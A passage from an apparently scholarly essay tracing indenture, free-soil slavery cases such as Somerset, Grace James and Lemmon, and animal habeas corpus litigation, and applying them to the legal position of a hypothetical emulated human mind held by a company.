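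Gokhale's resolution of 1910 followed from that complaint. He argued that a steady supply of indentured workers lowered "the whole position of the free Indian population". Muhammad Ali Jinnah, later the founder of Pakistan, told the council that the resolution's main aim was retaliation and that the labourers' interests came second. Natal took five or six thousand indentured labourers a year, so India could hurt the colony's economy by refusing to send any more.

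When the ban failed to win equal rights for free Indians in South Africa, the politicians turned against the whole system. After the defeat of 1912, activists took the campaign to the railway stations and pilgrim towns where recruiters worked. One pamphlet, printed in 20,000 copies in June 1915, warned villagers that the colonies were "not islands; they are hell". In Calcutta, volunteers from the Marwari trading community boarded trains to find recruits bound for the port. Kumar notes that Marwaris also ran mills and wanted cheap labour to stay in India.

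The treatment of women stirred the public most. Kunti, a labourer who had accused an overseer in Fiji of assaulting her, returned to India in 1914 and spoke in Calcutta. Two friends of Gandhi, Charles Andrews and William Pearson, went to Fiji in 1915 and reported murders, broken marriages and unions across caste and religion. Kumar argues that the campaigners cared more about these women's chastity than about them as workers. At a rally in Allahabad in January 1917, the poet Sarojini Naidu praised two brothers who had killed their sister to save the family's honour.

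Naidu's speech shows the risk of relying on allies. The campaigners helped free people from the plantations, but some also objected to freedoms women had found there, such as leaving a husband or choosing a new one.

### The stop of 1917 and the last contracts

Gokhale died in 1915. On 20 March 1916 Madan Mohan Malaviya, another Congress leader, moved a new resolution for abolition. As Kumar writes, the government accepted it on condition that Indian labour could still emigrate in some other form. The Viceroy, Lord Hardinge, announced that London had promised to abolish the system in due course. Coolitude wrongly records that the resolution was defeated. It also dates a similar promise from Hardinge to 1912, but the official record of that year's debate ends with Clark opposing the resolution outright.

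Hardinge's promise had no date, and protest meetings spread across India in January and February 1917 while officials designed a replacement for indenture. In March the government halted indentured emigration under its wartime powers, citing the shortage of ships and the army's need for recruits. Workers already overseas remained bound until colonial governments cancelled their contracts, which Fiji did from 1 January 1920. According to Coolitude, emigration resumed briefly after the war, and the last indentured workers reached Mauritius in 1925.

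The war therefore helped end indenture. Low demand for workers also contributed, because Mauritius had stopped needing new ones and the four colonies still recruiting in 1912 together took only about nine thousand a year. But a wartime lack of ships explains a pause better than a permanent end. Planters had survived earlier suspensions by waiting for the outcry to fade, and this time it continued.

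Doctrine still played a part. Gokhale's main complaint was a legal one, that a breach of contract should not be a crime. The campaigners also borrowed their vocabulary from the antislavery movement. They drew their demands from doctrine, although it was not enough to make the government agree.

### Whether indenture was slavery

Historians still disagree about whether to call indenture slavery. In *A New System of Slavery* (1974), Hugh Tinker found that indenture differed from chattel slavery only in being temporary. He stressed kidnapping, deaths at sea and the lack of family life on the plantations. Basudeo Mangru added that a slave was private property, whereas a contract suspended an indentured worker's freedom.

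Brij Lal, whose grandfather went to Fiji under indenture, studied the records of 45,439 emigrants from north India. The emigrants, including the women, came from every level of the caste system, and many belonged to a population already used to moving for work. Lal thought large-scale deception would have been hard to hide, because officials cancelled many recruiters' licences. He concluded that for many emigrants, especially from the lowest castes, indenture was an improvement on life at home. In a later chapter, *The ending of Indian indentured emigration*, Lal again asks for a more nuanced reading.

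Marina Carter's work on Mauritius supports the same conclusion. Returning workers recruited their neighbours, and foremen called *sirdars* became leaders of the new communities. Many emigrants therefore had someone to tell them what to expect. Carter later developed this argument with Crispin Bates. It fits what Fremantle told the council about his visits to recruiting depots, but fits less well with the findings of the Sanderson Committee, which doubted that most emigrants fully understood what lay ahead. Lal's evidence of cancelled licences is ambiguous, since it shows that officials caught some dishonest recruiters but also that there were many to catch.

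According to Kumar's survey of the debate, Prabhu Mohapatra and others still defend Tinker's position. They argue that workers were unfree because they could not withdraw their labour or renegotiate their wages. Lal's evidence on who emigrated and how they fared does not answer this argument, because a person can choose a contract, profit from it and still be unable to leave for five years. A court applying *Clyatt* would give the most weight to the inability to leave.

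### The Chinese trade to Cuba and Peru

Indenture was much worse for Chinese workers in Cuba. *The Voyage of the "Coolie" Ship Kate Hooper* (Plowman 2001) reports that traders brought 124,813 of them to the island between 1848 and 1874, and that 50 to 60 per cent died before their contracts ended. The contracts ran for eight years, so more than 80 per thousand died each year. The worst rate Clark reported for Indians was 26 per thousand.

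Planters bought the contracts at Havana and could resell them. *From Importation of Slaves to Migration of Laborers*, a 2010 study by the immigration lawyer Redman, reports that the first shipload sold for 170 pesos a man. From 1860 a worker who completed eight years had to sign again or leave Cuba within two months. About 100,000 more Chinese workers boarded ships for Peru, where many dug guano, bird droppings used as fertiliser.

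Many of these people did not know where they were going. In October 1857 the American ship *Kate Hooper* left Macao for Havana with 652 labourers who expected to reach San Francisco. They rebelled when they noticed the ship was sailing west, and later set fires below deck. The crew killed five men accused of leading the revolt. Chief Justice Taney, sitting as a circuit judge in Maryland, decided a lawsuit that arose from the voyage, but it was about the crew's extra pay.

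Officials tried to screen out unwilling emigrants. Redman reports that recruiters near Canton evaded this screening by using three ships. On the first, a captain asked each man whether he wished to emigrate. If he said no, the recruiters took him off, tortured him and brought him to the second ship, where another captain asked again. By the time a consul asked, most men said yes.

As in India, much of the pressure to end the trade in Chinese contract workers came from the country that supplied them. In 1874 China's government sent its own commission to Cuba, led by the official Chen Lanbin. It took 1,176 depositions from workers, most of whom said that recruiters had kidnapped or tricked them. Portugal had by then closed Macao to the trade, and an 1877 treaty between China and Spain ended contract emigration to Cuba.

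### The *María Luz*

A Japanese court did free some of these labourers, which counts against the claim that only politics can. In July 1872 the *María Luz*, a Peruvian ship carrying about 230 Chinese workers from Macao, stopped at Yokohama for repairs. One worker jumped overboard and swam to a British warship. British diplomats urged Japan to investigate, and the foreign minister, Soejima Taneomi, had the local authorities open a case.

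Ōe Taku, the presiding official, found that the captain had mistreated his passengers, and he allowed them to leave the ship. The captain then sued to enforce their contracts. His English lawyer argued that Japan could hardly object to such agreements when its own law let families bind their daughters to brothels for years. Ōe still refused to enforce the contracts, and the workers went home to China. Peru demanded compensation, but the Tsar of Russia, acting as arbitrator, ruled for Japan in 1875.

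In October 1872 the Japanese government ordered the release of women bound to brothels by such contracts, partly because the lawyer's argument had embarrassed it. The lawyer had not intended this result. Brothel owners soon found other ways to keep women bound to them.

The case shows that a judge can refuse to enforce an indenture without waiting for a popular movement. But Ōe had his government's support and Britain's encouragement, and no Japanese planter stood to lose a worker. Judges in British Guiana faced the opposite pressures. The ruling helped only the people aboard one ship, and the trade from Macao continued until Portugal closed it.

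### The US Act of 1862 and protection by exclusion

American captains carried many of the workers bound for Cuba, and northern opponents of slavery had been trying to end the practice since 1856. On 19 February 1862 President Lincoln signed "An Act to prohibit the 'Coolie Trade' by American Citizens in American Vessels", which made it a crime to fit out a ship to carry Chinese subjects "known as 'coolies'" abroad to be sold or held to service. Offenders faced a fine of up to $2,000 and up to a year in prison, and the government could seize the ship.

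The first draft covered only people taken "against their will and without their consent". Senator John Ten Eyck had those words removed. He said nobody would let traders ship and sell an African or a white man, even with the man's consent, and that fraud and duress made a Chinese worker's consent worthless. Five years before the Peonage Act, Congress had decided that consent could not excuse a trade in labour. Ten Eyck's reasoning was also racist, because he argued that the Chinese needed protection as "an inferior race".

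The Act exempted "free and voluntary emigration". To qualify, a Chinese passenger on an American ship needed a certificate from the US consul at the port of departure. The Act did not define "coolie", so in practice whether a ship could legally carry a passenger depended on the certificate.

Historians disagree about whether this law protected workers or began their exclusion. Redman reads it as the last American law against the slave trade. It targeted shipowners, closed a gap in laws that mentioned only Africans, and left Chinese people free to come to the United States. Two years later Congress even passed a law to encourage immigration by making contracts of up to a year enforceable if they did not amount to servitude.

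Moon-Ho Jung, quoted on the teaching website Immigration History, sees the Act as a source of American immigration restriction. In Jung's account, both sides of the slavery debate had come to agree that "coolies" did not belong in the country. According to the website, officials did not actively enforce the law because they had no reliable way to tell who was a "coolie".

Redman better explains what the sponsors wanted, but Jung shows more clearly what their categories made possible. An early sign was California's Anti-Coolie Act of April 1862, which imposed a monthly tax of $2.50 on most Chinese adults and was meant, according to its title, to "protect free white labor". In 1875 *An act supplementary to the acts in relation to immigration* kept the consular check but also required consuls to ask whether emigrants from China and Japan had contracts for "lewd and immoral purposes". Officials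 used it mainly against Chinese women. In 1882 Congress barred all Chinese labourers, including those who came voluntarily. Redman defends the original Act but accepts that its certificates were the first step towards these laws.

The Supreme Court's *Slaughter-House* remark about the "coolie" system offered protection only to workers inside the country. Congress increasingly chose to keep them out.

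### Licensed hosts and certified consent

No historian of indenture has written about emulations, so any lesson for the copy is an inference. Suppose a legislature hears of the copy's complaint and regulates the trade. Companies must have a licence to run emulations, and an official must ask each copy whether it agrees to work.

The consuls near Canton heard the men's answers but did not learn what had happened to them beforehand. A company could deceive an inspector more easily, and without torture. It could start the copy from the saved file and ask for its consent. If the copy refused, the company could delete it and start again with a different explanation of the job. The inspector would meet only the version that consented, so a certificate would mean little unless the inspector could also see a record of every earlier run.

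Gokhale's objection to criminal penalties suggests that the inspector would do better to ask what happens to a copy that refuses to work. Planters needed a magistrate to punish a worker lawfully, so their punishments left court records, which embarrassed Clark. A company could pause a copy, isolate it or cut off its contact with the volunteer's family without anyone's permission. Unless the law required the company to report such measures, the legislature would not have figures like those from British Guiana.

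Someone with political power would also have to care. Free Indians took up the labourers' cause partly because they suffered from the same insult, but it is hard to say who would share the copy's status. The volunteer's family might help, and so might human employees whose wages fall when companies use copies instead. Like the Marwari mill owners, those employees would have their own reasons, and they might be satisfied with a law that kept the copy from working and did nothing else for it.

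India could also put pressure on Natal by threatening to cut off its supply of workers, because the colony's planters needed thousands of new ones every year. A company that holds one good scan can make more workers from it without recruiting anybody, so it would hardly be affected if volunteers refused all further scans.

A ban on creating emulations would be the closest parallel to the American laws, and it would attract both people who fear for emulations and people who fear competition from them. It could prevent much servitude. But the copy already exists, and a ban alone would give it no right to stop work, move to another host or stay switched on. The ban might also give the company a reason to delete the copy before an inspector found it. India's 1917 ban left workers in Fiji bound for almost three more years, until the colony cancelled their contracts. A legislature that banned new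 emulations would have to decide separately what it owed to those already running.

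## Whether freedom gained in one place survives a move

A legislature can protect emulations only within its own territory, and a company that dislikes the law can move them to a server abroad. Courts in Britain and the United States faced a similar problem between the 1770s and 1860, because owners took enslaved people to places without slavery and then wanted to take them home. Some judges held that living on free soil ended a person's slavery for good, while others held that it only suspended it until the person returned.

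### Comity

Most of these cases depended on comity, a court's choice to respect another state's law when nothing obliges it to. American judges usually relied on the account of comity by Joseph Story, a Supreme Court justice, and Justice Nelson quoted him at length in a separate opinion in *Dred Scott*. According to Story, a country's laws have no force of their own beyond its borders. If local law is silent, a court presumes that its own government has tacitly adopted the foreign rule, unless that rule conflicts with local policy or harms local interests.

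Slaveholders and enslaved people both relied on comity. A slaveholder visiting Boston wanted Massachusetts to respect the law of Louisiana, while a woman who had lived in Illinois wanted Missouri to respect the law of Illinois. Story's exception for policy and interests let a judge refuse either request.

### Owners who travelled with enslaved people

Scotland went further than England. John Wedderburn had brought Joseph Knight from Jamaica, and their dispute reached the Court of Session in Edinburgh. According to WEA Lothian Women's Forum's *Slavery scenes banner*, all twelve judges denied that Wedderburn could send Knight back against his will, though three thought he had a right to Knight's unpaid service for life. National Records of Scotland's *The Joseph Knight case* quotes the court's ruling of 15 January 1778 that a master's power under Jamaican law was unjust and "could not be supported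 in this country to any extent". Mansfield had stopped only forcible removal, but according to The Edinburgh Reporter's *Eighteenth century case of Knight v Wedderburn commemorated at Court of Session* (2022), Scottish courts could also protect people who wanted to leave domestic service.

A judge who followed *Knight* would therefore let the copy stop working as well as stay in the country. But the Edinburgh judges ruled only for "this country" and did not decide what would happen if Knight returned to Jamaica.

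In 1836 a Mrs Slater brought a young enslaved girl named Med from New Orleans to Boston. The Slaters claimed only the right to keep Med during their stay and to take her home. In *Commonwealth v. Aves*, Chief Justice Shaw rejected the claim, holding that no Massachusetts law allowed anyone to detain or remove her by force. He did not think her arrival had altered her status. He also rejected comity as a basis for the claim, because it would let any visiting slaveholder exercise an owner's powers in the state.

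The Slaters also argued that personal property belongs to its owner wherever the owner takes it. Shaw replied that this applies only to things that every nation treats as property. The company could make the Slaters' argument more effectively, since nearly every country recognises copyright in software. The copy's lawyer would have to show that an emulation is more like Med than like the Slaters' ordinary belongings.

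Shaw remarked, without deciding the point, that an enslaved person who went home willingly would still be a slave. Med was too young to consent, and her enslaved mother could not act for her. The court took Med into temporary custody so that someone could apply to become her guardian.

In New York, an even shorter visit was enough to free enslaved people. In November 1852, Juliet Lemmon of Virginia was taking eight enslaved people, five of them children, to Texas by sea and landed in New York to change ships. Louis Napoleon, a Black New Yorker, applied for habeas corpus, and a judge freed all eight a week later. The New York Court of Appeals upheld that decision in *Lemmon v. The People* (1860). Lemmon's lawyer, Charles O'Conor, argued that slavery had once been lawful in New York and that judges had no power to abolish it. But the legislature had already passed a statute freeing any enslaved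 person whose owner voluntarily brought them into the state, even in transit, and the court held that judges could not use comity to override it.

Gordan (2018), in *The Lemmon Slave Case*, calls the decision the strongest statement against slavery by any state's highest court before the Civil War. An appeal was pending before the US Supreme Court when the war began.

Shaw and the New York legislature gave people protections that worked differently once a person left the state. In Massachusetts, a slaveholder merely lacked the legal power to hold Med, which another state could supply. New York's statute declared people free, which gave them a new status they could ask other states to respect.

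### The Slave, Grace

Grace James, whom some historians call Grace Jones, came to England from Antigua in 1822 as the domestic slave of a Mrs Allan and returned with her the following year. According to Auchmuty, in *The Slave, Grace (1827)*, she lived as a free woman in Antigua until she offended Mrs Allan in some trivial way. She was then flogged in public and told she was still a slave.

In 1825 a customs officer seized James on the ground that Mrs Allan had imported her illegally. Parliament had banned the slave trade, so bringing James to Antigua as a slave was illegal if she had become free in England. Auchmuty, in a longer account in the Law Gazette, says abolitionist customs officers arranged the seizure. Ganz (2025), in *Liberty in “Parenthesis”*, instead describes James surrendering herself to them as contraband. The court in Antigua ordered her return to the Allans, and the case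 went to the High Court of Admiralty in London.

Lord Stowell ruled against James in 1827. He said that Mansfield's judgment applied only to England, where the law had protected her from her owner without ending the owner's rights. Those rights could take effect again once she was back in Antigua. Stowell pointed out that England discouraged slavery at home while giving the trade in its colonies "an almost unbounded protection" (quoted in Wong 2009, *Neither Fugitive nor Free*). He thought it implausible that one cautious judgment about England had undone that protection.

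*Somerset* seems to conflict with this reasoning. If only positive law can support slavery, some law of Antigua had to make James a slave when she landed. The American antislavery book *Despotism in America* objected that Antigua had no such statute, and that a 1705 law had made English common law binding there and voided all customs that contradicted it. Stowell relied on ancient custom. Shaw later agreed that settled custom could count as positive law, but that does not answer the objection about the 1705 law.

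Stowell also assumed that James had gone back voluntarily. Auchmuty accepts this, but Kaufmann writes that Mrs Allan took her against her will. James's lawyer, Christopher Robinson, told the court that she had denied going willingly. Her consent may not have affected the result. In a later appeal, lawyers said that Jack Martin had been living in freedom aboard a King's ship when he was taken off by force. Wong reports that Stowell saw nothing to distinguish the case from James's and ruled against Martin too.

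Robinson then succeeded Stowell as judge. When the Allans asked for James back, he refused and awarded them damages instead. Auchmuty concludes that James gained her freedom in fact but not in law. Her freedom resulted from the change of judge, and Stowell's rule remained.

The rule trapped other people in England. Mary Prince came to London from Antigua in 1828 and left her owner's household. She wanted to go home as a free woman, but her owner refused to free her, so she would have become a slave again if she returned.

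### Missouri's rule and its reversal

Missouri permitted slavery, yet for decades its judges freed people whose owners had taken them to live on free soil. Lawyers called the rule "once free, always free". In *Winny v. Whitesides*, the first of these rulings, the state supreme court held that an owner who had lost her right to a slave by living in Illinois did not regain it by moving to Missouri. Missouri Judiciary, the state courts' news service, credits the rulings largely to two judges, Mathias McGirk and George Tompkins.

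Courts in other slave states made similar decisions. In Louisiana, until the legislature changed the rule in 1846, an owner who took an enslaved person to France could not later re-enslave that person.

One of the Missouri cases, *Rachel v. Walker*, closely resembled Dred Scott's. An army officer had kept Rachel at Fort Snelling, where Scott later lived, and the court held that officers had no more right than anyone else to keep slaves there. Scott sued Emerson's widow Irene in the state courts, and a jury found for him. But since the mid-1840s the Missouri Supreme Court's decisions had been turning against people who sued for freedom, and in March 1852 it reversed his victory. *A Nation Divided, a State Divided, a Court Divided* (2022) presents the two-to-one vote as an early sign of the divisions that led to the Civil War.

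In *Scott v. Emerson*, Judge Scott (no relation to the plaintiff) asked why Missouri should confiscate its own citizens' property to enforce another state's law. Free soil bordered Missouri on almost three sides. If two days in Illinois could free someone, he saw no reason why six hours should not, so a master might lose a slave by sending him across the border after stray cattle. He also cited Stowell's ruling. His political reason was that "times now are not as they were" when the court decided the earlier cases. He accused the opponents of slavery of trying to destroy the government and said Missouri should not encourage them.

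Judge Hamilton Gamble dissented, although he too complained about abolitionists. He argued that an owner who chose to live in Illinois knew its law and had in effect signed a deed of emancipation. Missouri courts routinely respected rights acquired elsewhere, and he thought public anger was no reason to stop. Gamble was more convincing than the majority about the precedents. But comity was optional, so the old rule protected people only as long as Missouri's judges chose to follow it.

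Gamble thought nobody could be ignorant enough to suppose that people freed by their owner's will would become slaves again by moving to a stricter state. Yet the Mississippi Supreme Court soon refused to recognise even a formal grant of freedom, in *Mitchell v. Wells* (1859). A free woman in Ohio had claimed a watch, a bed and $3,000 left to her in her father's Mississippi will. Harris, writing for the court, held that someone who had been a slave in Mississippi could acquire no rights there by being freed elsewhere.

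### Nelson's concurrence

Nelson agreed with Taney that Scott should lose, but he did not rule on Black citizenship or on Congress's power over the territories. He held that Missouri alone could decide what effect a stay in Illinois had on Scott's status, and that federal courts had to follow its decision.

Nelson reasoned that Scott had been free in Illinois only because Illinois refused to apply Missouri's law, and that Missouri was equally entitled to refuse to apply Illinois law when Scott returned. Scott's lawyers cited Ulrik Huber, a Dutch jurist who wrote that a person's legal status follows them from place to place. Nelson replied that Huber meant the status a person has at home, and that Scott's home was still Missouri because the army could have recalled Emerson from his posts at any moment.

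Nelson's account of what each state could do is sound, but he assumed that a person remains a slave unless a court gives effect to another state's law. Mansfield had assumed the opposite, that a captor needs a law permitting him to hold the person. Nelson's assumption was easy to make in Missouri, where slavery was lawful. A country with no law on emulations would have to choose between the two assumptions.

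### Moving the copy's file abroad

These judges were ruling on human beings, so we can only infer how their rules would apply to the copy. Suppose a court orders the company to release the copy, but the company sends the file to a country that treats emulations as software. Under Stowell's rule, the copy's freedom ends at the border. Under Missouri's old rule, it continues only if the new country's courts have adopted that rule and keep it. Either way, the court that freed the copy cannot control how foreign courts treat it.

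The copy does have an argument that Grace James lacked. She had been a slave in Antigua before she went to England, so that status could revive. A copy that first ran in a protecting country was never a slave before the move, so a judge who followed Stowell would need some other reason to let the company hold it. Companies could avoid this by starting every copy in a country that gives it no protection.

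Nelson's point about home helps the company. A host can move a copy at any moment, as the army could move Emerson, so the company might argue that the copy's only home is the company's headquarters. The copy might answer that its home is the volunteer's, where it remembers living.

A formal judgment would probably help the copy more than a long stay on free soil. Judge Scott allowed for this by describing Stowell's rule as covering people whom no court had declared free while they were on free soil. The volunteer's sister should therefore get a ruling on the copy's status before the company moves it, though a country as hostile as Mississippi might ignore the ruling too.

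### Paused files and files in transit

A paused copy cannot object or agree to being moved. The company could pause it in a protecting country and restart it abroad before it had any chance to ask for help. In Med's case, Shaw did not treat her inability to consent as permission to take her, and a judge could likewise appoint a guardian for a paused copy. The company would object that Med was awake and under someone's control, whereas a paused copy is not being made to do anything.

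Files also cross countries on their way elsewhere. *Lemmon* suggests that a country could free a copy that spends one night on a server there, if its legislature has provided for this. Judge Scott's worry about six hours is more reasonable when the visit lasts a few milliseconds and the network sets the route. The New York court left open whether its statute covered a ship driven into port by bad weather, and a file that a network sends through a country by accident seems similar.

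A country that wanted data-centre business might make an exception for visitors. Pennsylvania once let travelling slaveholders keep their slaves in the state for up to six months. A similar rule for emulations would let a company move its copies out just before each deadline and then bring them back.

Companies could also put servers on ships. In *Forbes v Cochrane and Cockburn*, people who had escaped from a plantation in Florida reached a British warship, and two judges treated the ship as an island under English law. By analogy, a server ship would be under the law of the country whose flag it flew, so the company would choose a flag whose law suited it.

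### One claimant in two countries

Each person in these cases was in only one place at a time. A company could run one copy of an emulated mind in a country that protects emulated minds and an identical copy abroad, both with the volunteer's memories. No court has decided a comparable case.

If the law treats the two as separate individuals, a ruling that frees one does not free the other, which has never been on free soil. If it treats them as one person, the copy abroad could argue under Missouri's old rule that it became free when its twin did. But the company could use the same theory against them by persuading the copy abroad to sign an agreement and then claiming that the signature bound both.

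Even an ordinary transfer raises this problem, because a computer usually moves a file by writing a duplicate at the destination and then deleting the original. The company could argue that the copy a court freed no longer exists, and that the one abroad has never lived anywhere else. "Once free, always free" would then protect the new copy only if a court held that a duplicate inherits the original's freedom.

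The nearest comparison for a copied mind is the child of an enslaved person, though it is imperfect. Shaw cited a Pennsylvania ruling about a child whose mother had escaped from slavery and given birth in the state. The Constitution required free states to return people who escaped, but the court held that this did not apply to the child, who had not escaped. A copy that the company made in a protecting country could use this reasoning, but if the copy were made abroad, its place of birth would favour the company.

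### Removal before a writ can arrive

Habeas corpus sometimes worked because ships were slow. In 1786 a master forced Henry Demane onto a ship bound for Barbados. Two of Demane's friends went to the campaigner Granville Sharp, who obtained a writ. An officer reached the ship two days later, when it was already under sail.

In 1774 John Annis's former master, William Kirkpatrick, had him tied up and carried aboard a ship for St Kitts. Olaudah Equiano, a sailor and writer who had himself been enslaved, whitened his face to get close enough to serve Kirkpatrick with a writ. The judge released Kirkpatrick on bail after he said he no longer had Annis in his custody. Annis remained a slave in St Kitts.

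The company could give Kirkpatrick's answer, that it did not have the person in custody, within seconds of hearing about a petition. A file that holds a whole human brain might take days to send, but a company with an up-to-date backup abroad would only have to start the backup and delete the local file.

A court would therefore have to act before the company knew about the case. By the time of *Aves*, Massachusetts had changed its procedure so that the writ required the sheriff to take the prisoner into custody before summoning the captor. A judge could likewise send officers to take control of the servers before notifying the company, but that would not stop anyone from starting a backup in another country.

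The court would have more power over the company's managers if they lived within its jurisdiction. It could order them to bring the file back and jail them if they refused. They might then return the file but keep a copy, which Kirkpatrick could not have done with Annis.

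## Whether slavery precedents reach beyond the human species: the animal cases

Somerset, Scott, Bailey and Grace James were all human, and the company could argue that their cases protect only humans. American judges have already heard that argument in cases about animals. Since 2011, campaigners have gone to court for captive orcas, elephants and chimpanzees, relying on the Thirteenth Amendment, *Somerset* and *Lemmon*. No American court has released an animal on these grounds, but the judges gave several reasons, and some of them would not defeat an emulation's claim.

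### The orcas' Thirteenth Amendment claim

In October 2011, People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA) and five individuals sued SeaWorld on behalf of five orcas, including Tilikum. They alleged that SeaWorld was keeping the orcas as slaves at its parks in Orlando and San Diego by separating them from their families, making them perform tricks, and breeding them through artificial insemination and sperm collection. The plaintiffs accepted that no court had applied the Thirteenth Amendment to non-persons, but they asked the judge to find that SeaWorld's treatment of the orcas was the kind of domination the amendment forbids. A lawyer for an emulated mind might likewise begin by arguing that its condition is slavery, and address its legal status later.

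In February 2012 Judge Jeffrey Miller of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California rejected the argument and dismissed the case, *Tilikum v. Sea World Parks & Entertainment, Inc.*, relying on the Thirteenth Amendment's wording and history. He cited the Webster's definition that Justice Brewer had used in *Hodges*, which describes slavery as one person's subjection to another's will. He also reasoned that the Emancipation Proclamation freed "persons held as slaves", and that the amendment permits forced labour as a punishment for crime, of which courts convict only persons. The Supreme Court had also written in the *Slaughter-House Cases* that the word "involuntary" "can only apply to human beings".

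That last quotation is weaker support than it looks. The butchers in *Slaughter-House* had argued that "servitude" included burdens on property, similar to a right of way over land. The Supreme Court was explaining that the amendment concerned people, not land, so it had no reason to consider whether anything other than a human could have a will.

The plaintiffs also pointed out that courts had widened other constitutional guarantees as society changed. Judge Miller replied that phrases such as "due process" allow for this, but that the Thirteenth Amendment's only purpose is to abolish slavery. He called slavery and involuntary servitude "uniquely human activities". He did not compare the orcas' performances with human work, so his reasoning would not protect the copy just because it does an accountant's job.

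In its *'Tilikum v. SeaWorld' Case Summary*, PETA complains that the judge never considered whether SeaWorld had enslaved the orcas. He didn't need to, because he had decided that the amendment protects only humans. PETA's other complaint, that nothing in the text limits the ban to one species, is more useful to an emulation. Judge Miller used "person" and "human" interchangeably, which made no difference to the orcas because he thought they were neither. An emulation might be a person without being human, and a later judge, who would not be bound by a trial court's order, would have to decide which of the two the amendment requires.

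### Why New York's highest court refused Happy

Habeas corpus looked more promising to campaigners because judges had developed it case by case. In 2018 the Nonhuman Rights Project, a group that seeks legal rights for animals, applied for the writ on behalf of Happy, an Asian elephant it wanted moved from the Bronx Zoo to a sanctuary. Happy had lived at the zoo for about forty years and no longer shared an enclosure with another elephant. The trial judge found that Happy was intelligent and autonomous, but followed earlier New York rulings that limited the writ to humans.

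In *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Breheny* (2022), the New York Court of Appeals ruled 5–2 against Happy the elephant. In 1860, the same court had upheld the freedom of the people Juliet Lemmon had enslaved.

Chief Judge Janet DiFiore wrote for the majority that the writ protects humans "because they are humans with certain fundamental liberty rights recognized by law". An animal's intelligence or autonomy therefore made no difference. She added that no court in New York or any other state had ever applied the writ to an animal. (Judge Rowan Wilson, dissenting, cited an Argentine court that in 2016 ordered a zoo to send a chimpanzee called Cecilia to a sanctuary in Brazil.)

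DiFiore also wrote that legal persons can usually bear duties as well as hold rights, while animals can't bear duties either individually or collectively. Her inclusion of collective capacity accounts for infants in the same way as Richard Cupp's argument, since infants can't bear duties themselves but belong to a human community that can. On corporations, DiFiore answered that humans act through them, that they bear duties, and that they can't use habeas corpus anyway because nobody can hold a corporation in custody.

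DiFiore's most practical objection was that recognising Happy as a person would have an "enormous destabilizing impact on modern society", since farmers, pet owners and medical researchers would have to defend against similar petitions. The dissenters thought that elephants could use the writ and that domestic animals were different. DiFiore replied that pigs, dogs and chickens also have some intelligence, and that many of them are confined far more tightly than Happy. This was a fair criticism, because neither dissenter gave a clear rule for deciding which species qualify. DiFiore concluded that supporters of animal rights should take their case to the legislature.

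### How the dissenters used slavery cases

Wilson argued that the majority had misunderstood the history of the writ. Enslaved people had used it while the law treated them as chattel, so Happy's status as property could not decide the case. From *Somerset*, *Lemmon* and other cases he concluded that judges can use the writ for anyone, "even when positive law says otherwise".

Neither *Somerset* nor *Lemmon* freed captives whose detention local law allowed. No local law authorized the detention in *Somerset*, and local law freed the captives in *Lemmon*. Such cases did not help Happy the elephant much, because state and federal law regulate zoos and the Nonhuman Rights Project did not dispute that the Bronx Zoo complied. They could help an emulation more in a country with no law on emulated minds.

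Wilson's examples from family law are more useful. In eighteenth-century England a husband could legally restrain his wife, and a father had the right to custody of his children. In 1774 Mansfield considered a dispute over six-year-old Anne Bissell, whose father had mistreated her mother and gone bankrupt. He acknowledged the father's right, then placed the girl in a school where both parents could visit her. Wilson used this case to answer another of the majority's arguments, that the writ leads to release, whereas the Nonhuman Rights Project wanted only to move Happy from one captivity to another.

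Wilson was also wary of comparing captive animals to slaves. His opinion opens with Ota Benga, a Mbuti man whom the Bronx Zoo displayed in its monkey house in 1906. Wilson warned that racists had compared Black people to animals to justify enslaving them, and that campaigners who compare captive animals to slaves can repeat the insult. He preferred to say that an elephant is not a person and then ask what rights it should have. DiFiore still called the dissenters' comparison "odious".

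Judge Jenny Rivera attacked the majority's reliance on species. She wrote that the majority assumed what it needed to prove by saying humans have the writ because they are human, and gave no reason why one kind of animal may use the writ and another may not. She pointed to Standing Bear, whom the government had tried to exclude from the meaning of "person". She thought the writ should be open to "any other autonomous being, regardless of species". She would have ordered Happy's transfer at once, whereas Wilson wanted a trial judge to weigh the harm to Happy against the value of keeping her at the zoo.

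Rivera showed that the majority had not explained why species matters. DiFiore could have replied that the law often draws lines for certainty, and that a test of autonomy would force judges to assess each claimant's mind. That is a practical reason for drawing the line at species, but it does not explain why an autonomous nonhuman should stay captive.

### Colorado, Michigan and Hawaii

Later courts have sided with the majority. In the Colorado Supreme Court's *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Cheyenne Mountain Zoological Society* (2025), all six participating justices ruled against five African elephants. Colorado's habeas statute covers "any person", and Justice Berkenkotter concluded from dictionaries and the state's general definition of "person" that the legislature meant human beings. The general definition supports that conclusion less well than the dictionaries do, because it includes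 corporations, trusts and any "other legal entity". She also wrote that habeas protection depends on being a person, not on passing a test of autonomy.

A three-judge panel of the Michigan Court of Appeals dealt more directly with slavery in October 2025, in *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc v DeYoung Family Zoo, LLC*, a case about seven chimpanzees at a roadside zoo. Judge Matthew Ackerman wrote that the comparison with slavery "cuts the other way", because the atrocity was that "the law permitted persons to be treated as property". Even the clause of the Constitution that counted three-fifths of the enslaved population called them "Persons". He described slavery and similar wrongs as "failures to honor human personhood, not expansions of it beyond the human species".

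Ackerman's account is a better answer to Wilson than DiFiore gave, because it explains why the slavery cases might apply only to humans. On that account, a court that freed an enslaved person was correcting a mistake about someone who had always been a person, not creating a new kind of person.

Ackerman's remaining reasons are less convincing. He wrote that animals "simply are not members of the political community", but Standing Bear was not a member of that community either, and Judge Dundy still freed him. Ackerman also quoted Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century philosopher, who thought people could not make a covenant with animals because animals do not understand human speech. Justice Elizabeth Welch criticised this test in her dissent when the Michigan Supreme Court refused permission for a further appeal in *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v DeYoung Family Zoo, LLC* in July 2026.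 She wrote that if nobody could be a person without agreeing to obey the law, infants and people with severe illnesses would have no right to habeas corpus.

Welch also told the story of Bruno, a chimpanzee in a biomedical laboratory whom researchers had taught some sign language. When a researcher asked for his name, Bruno signed "KEY OUT". One anecdote cannot show how much Bruno understood, but his answer resembles the request the copy makes in the running example. Welch's colleagues refused to review the case, saying only that they were not persuaded to do so. In August the Nonhuman Rights Project filed a *Motion for Reconsideration* (2026).

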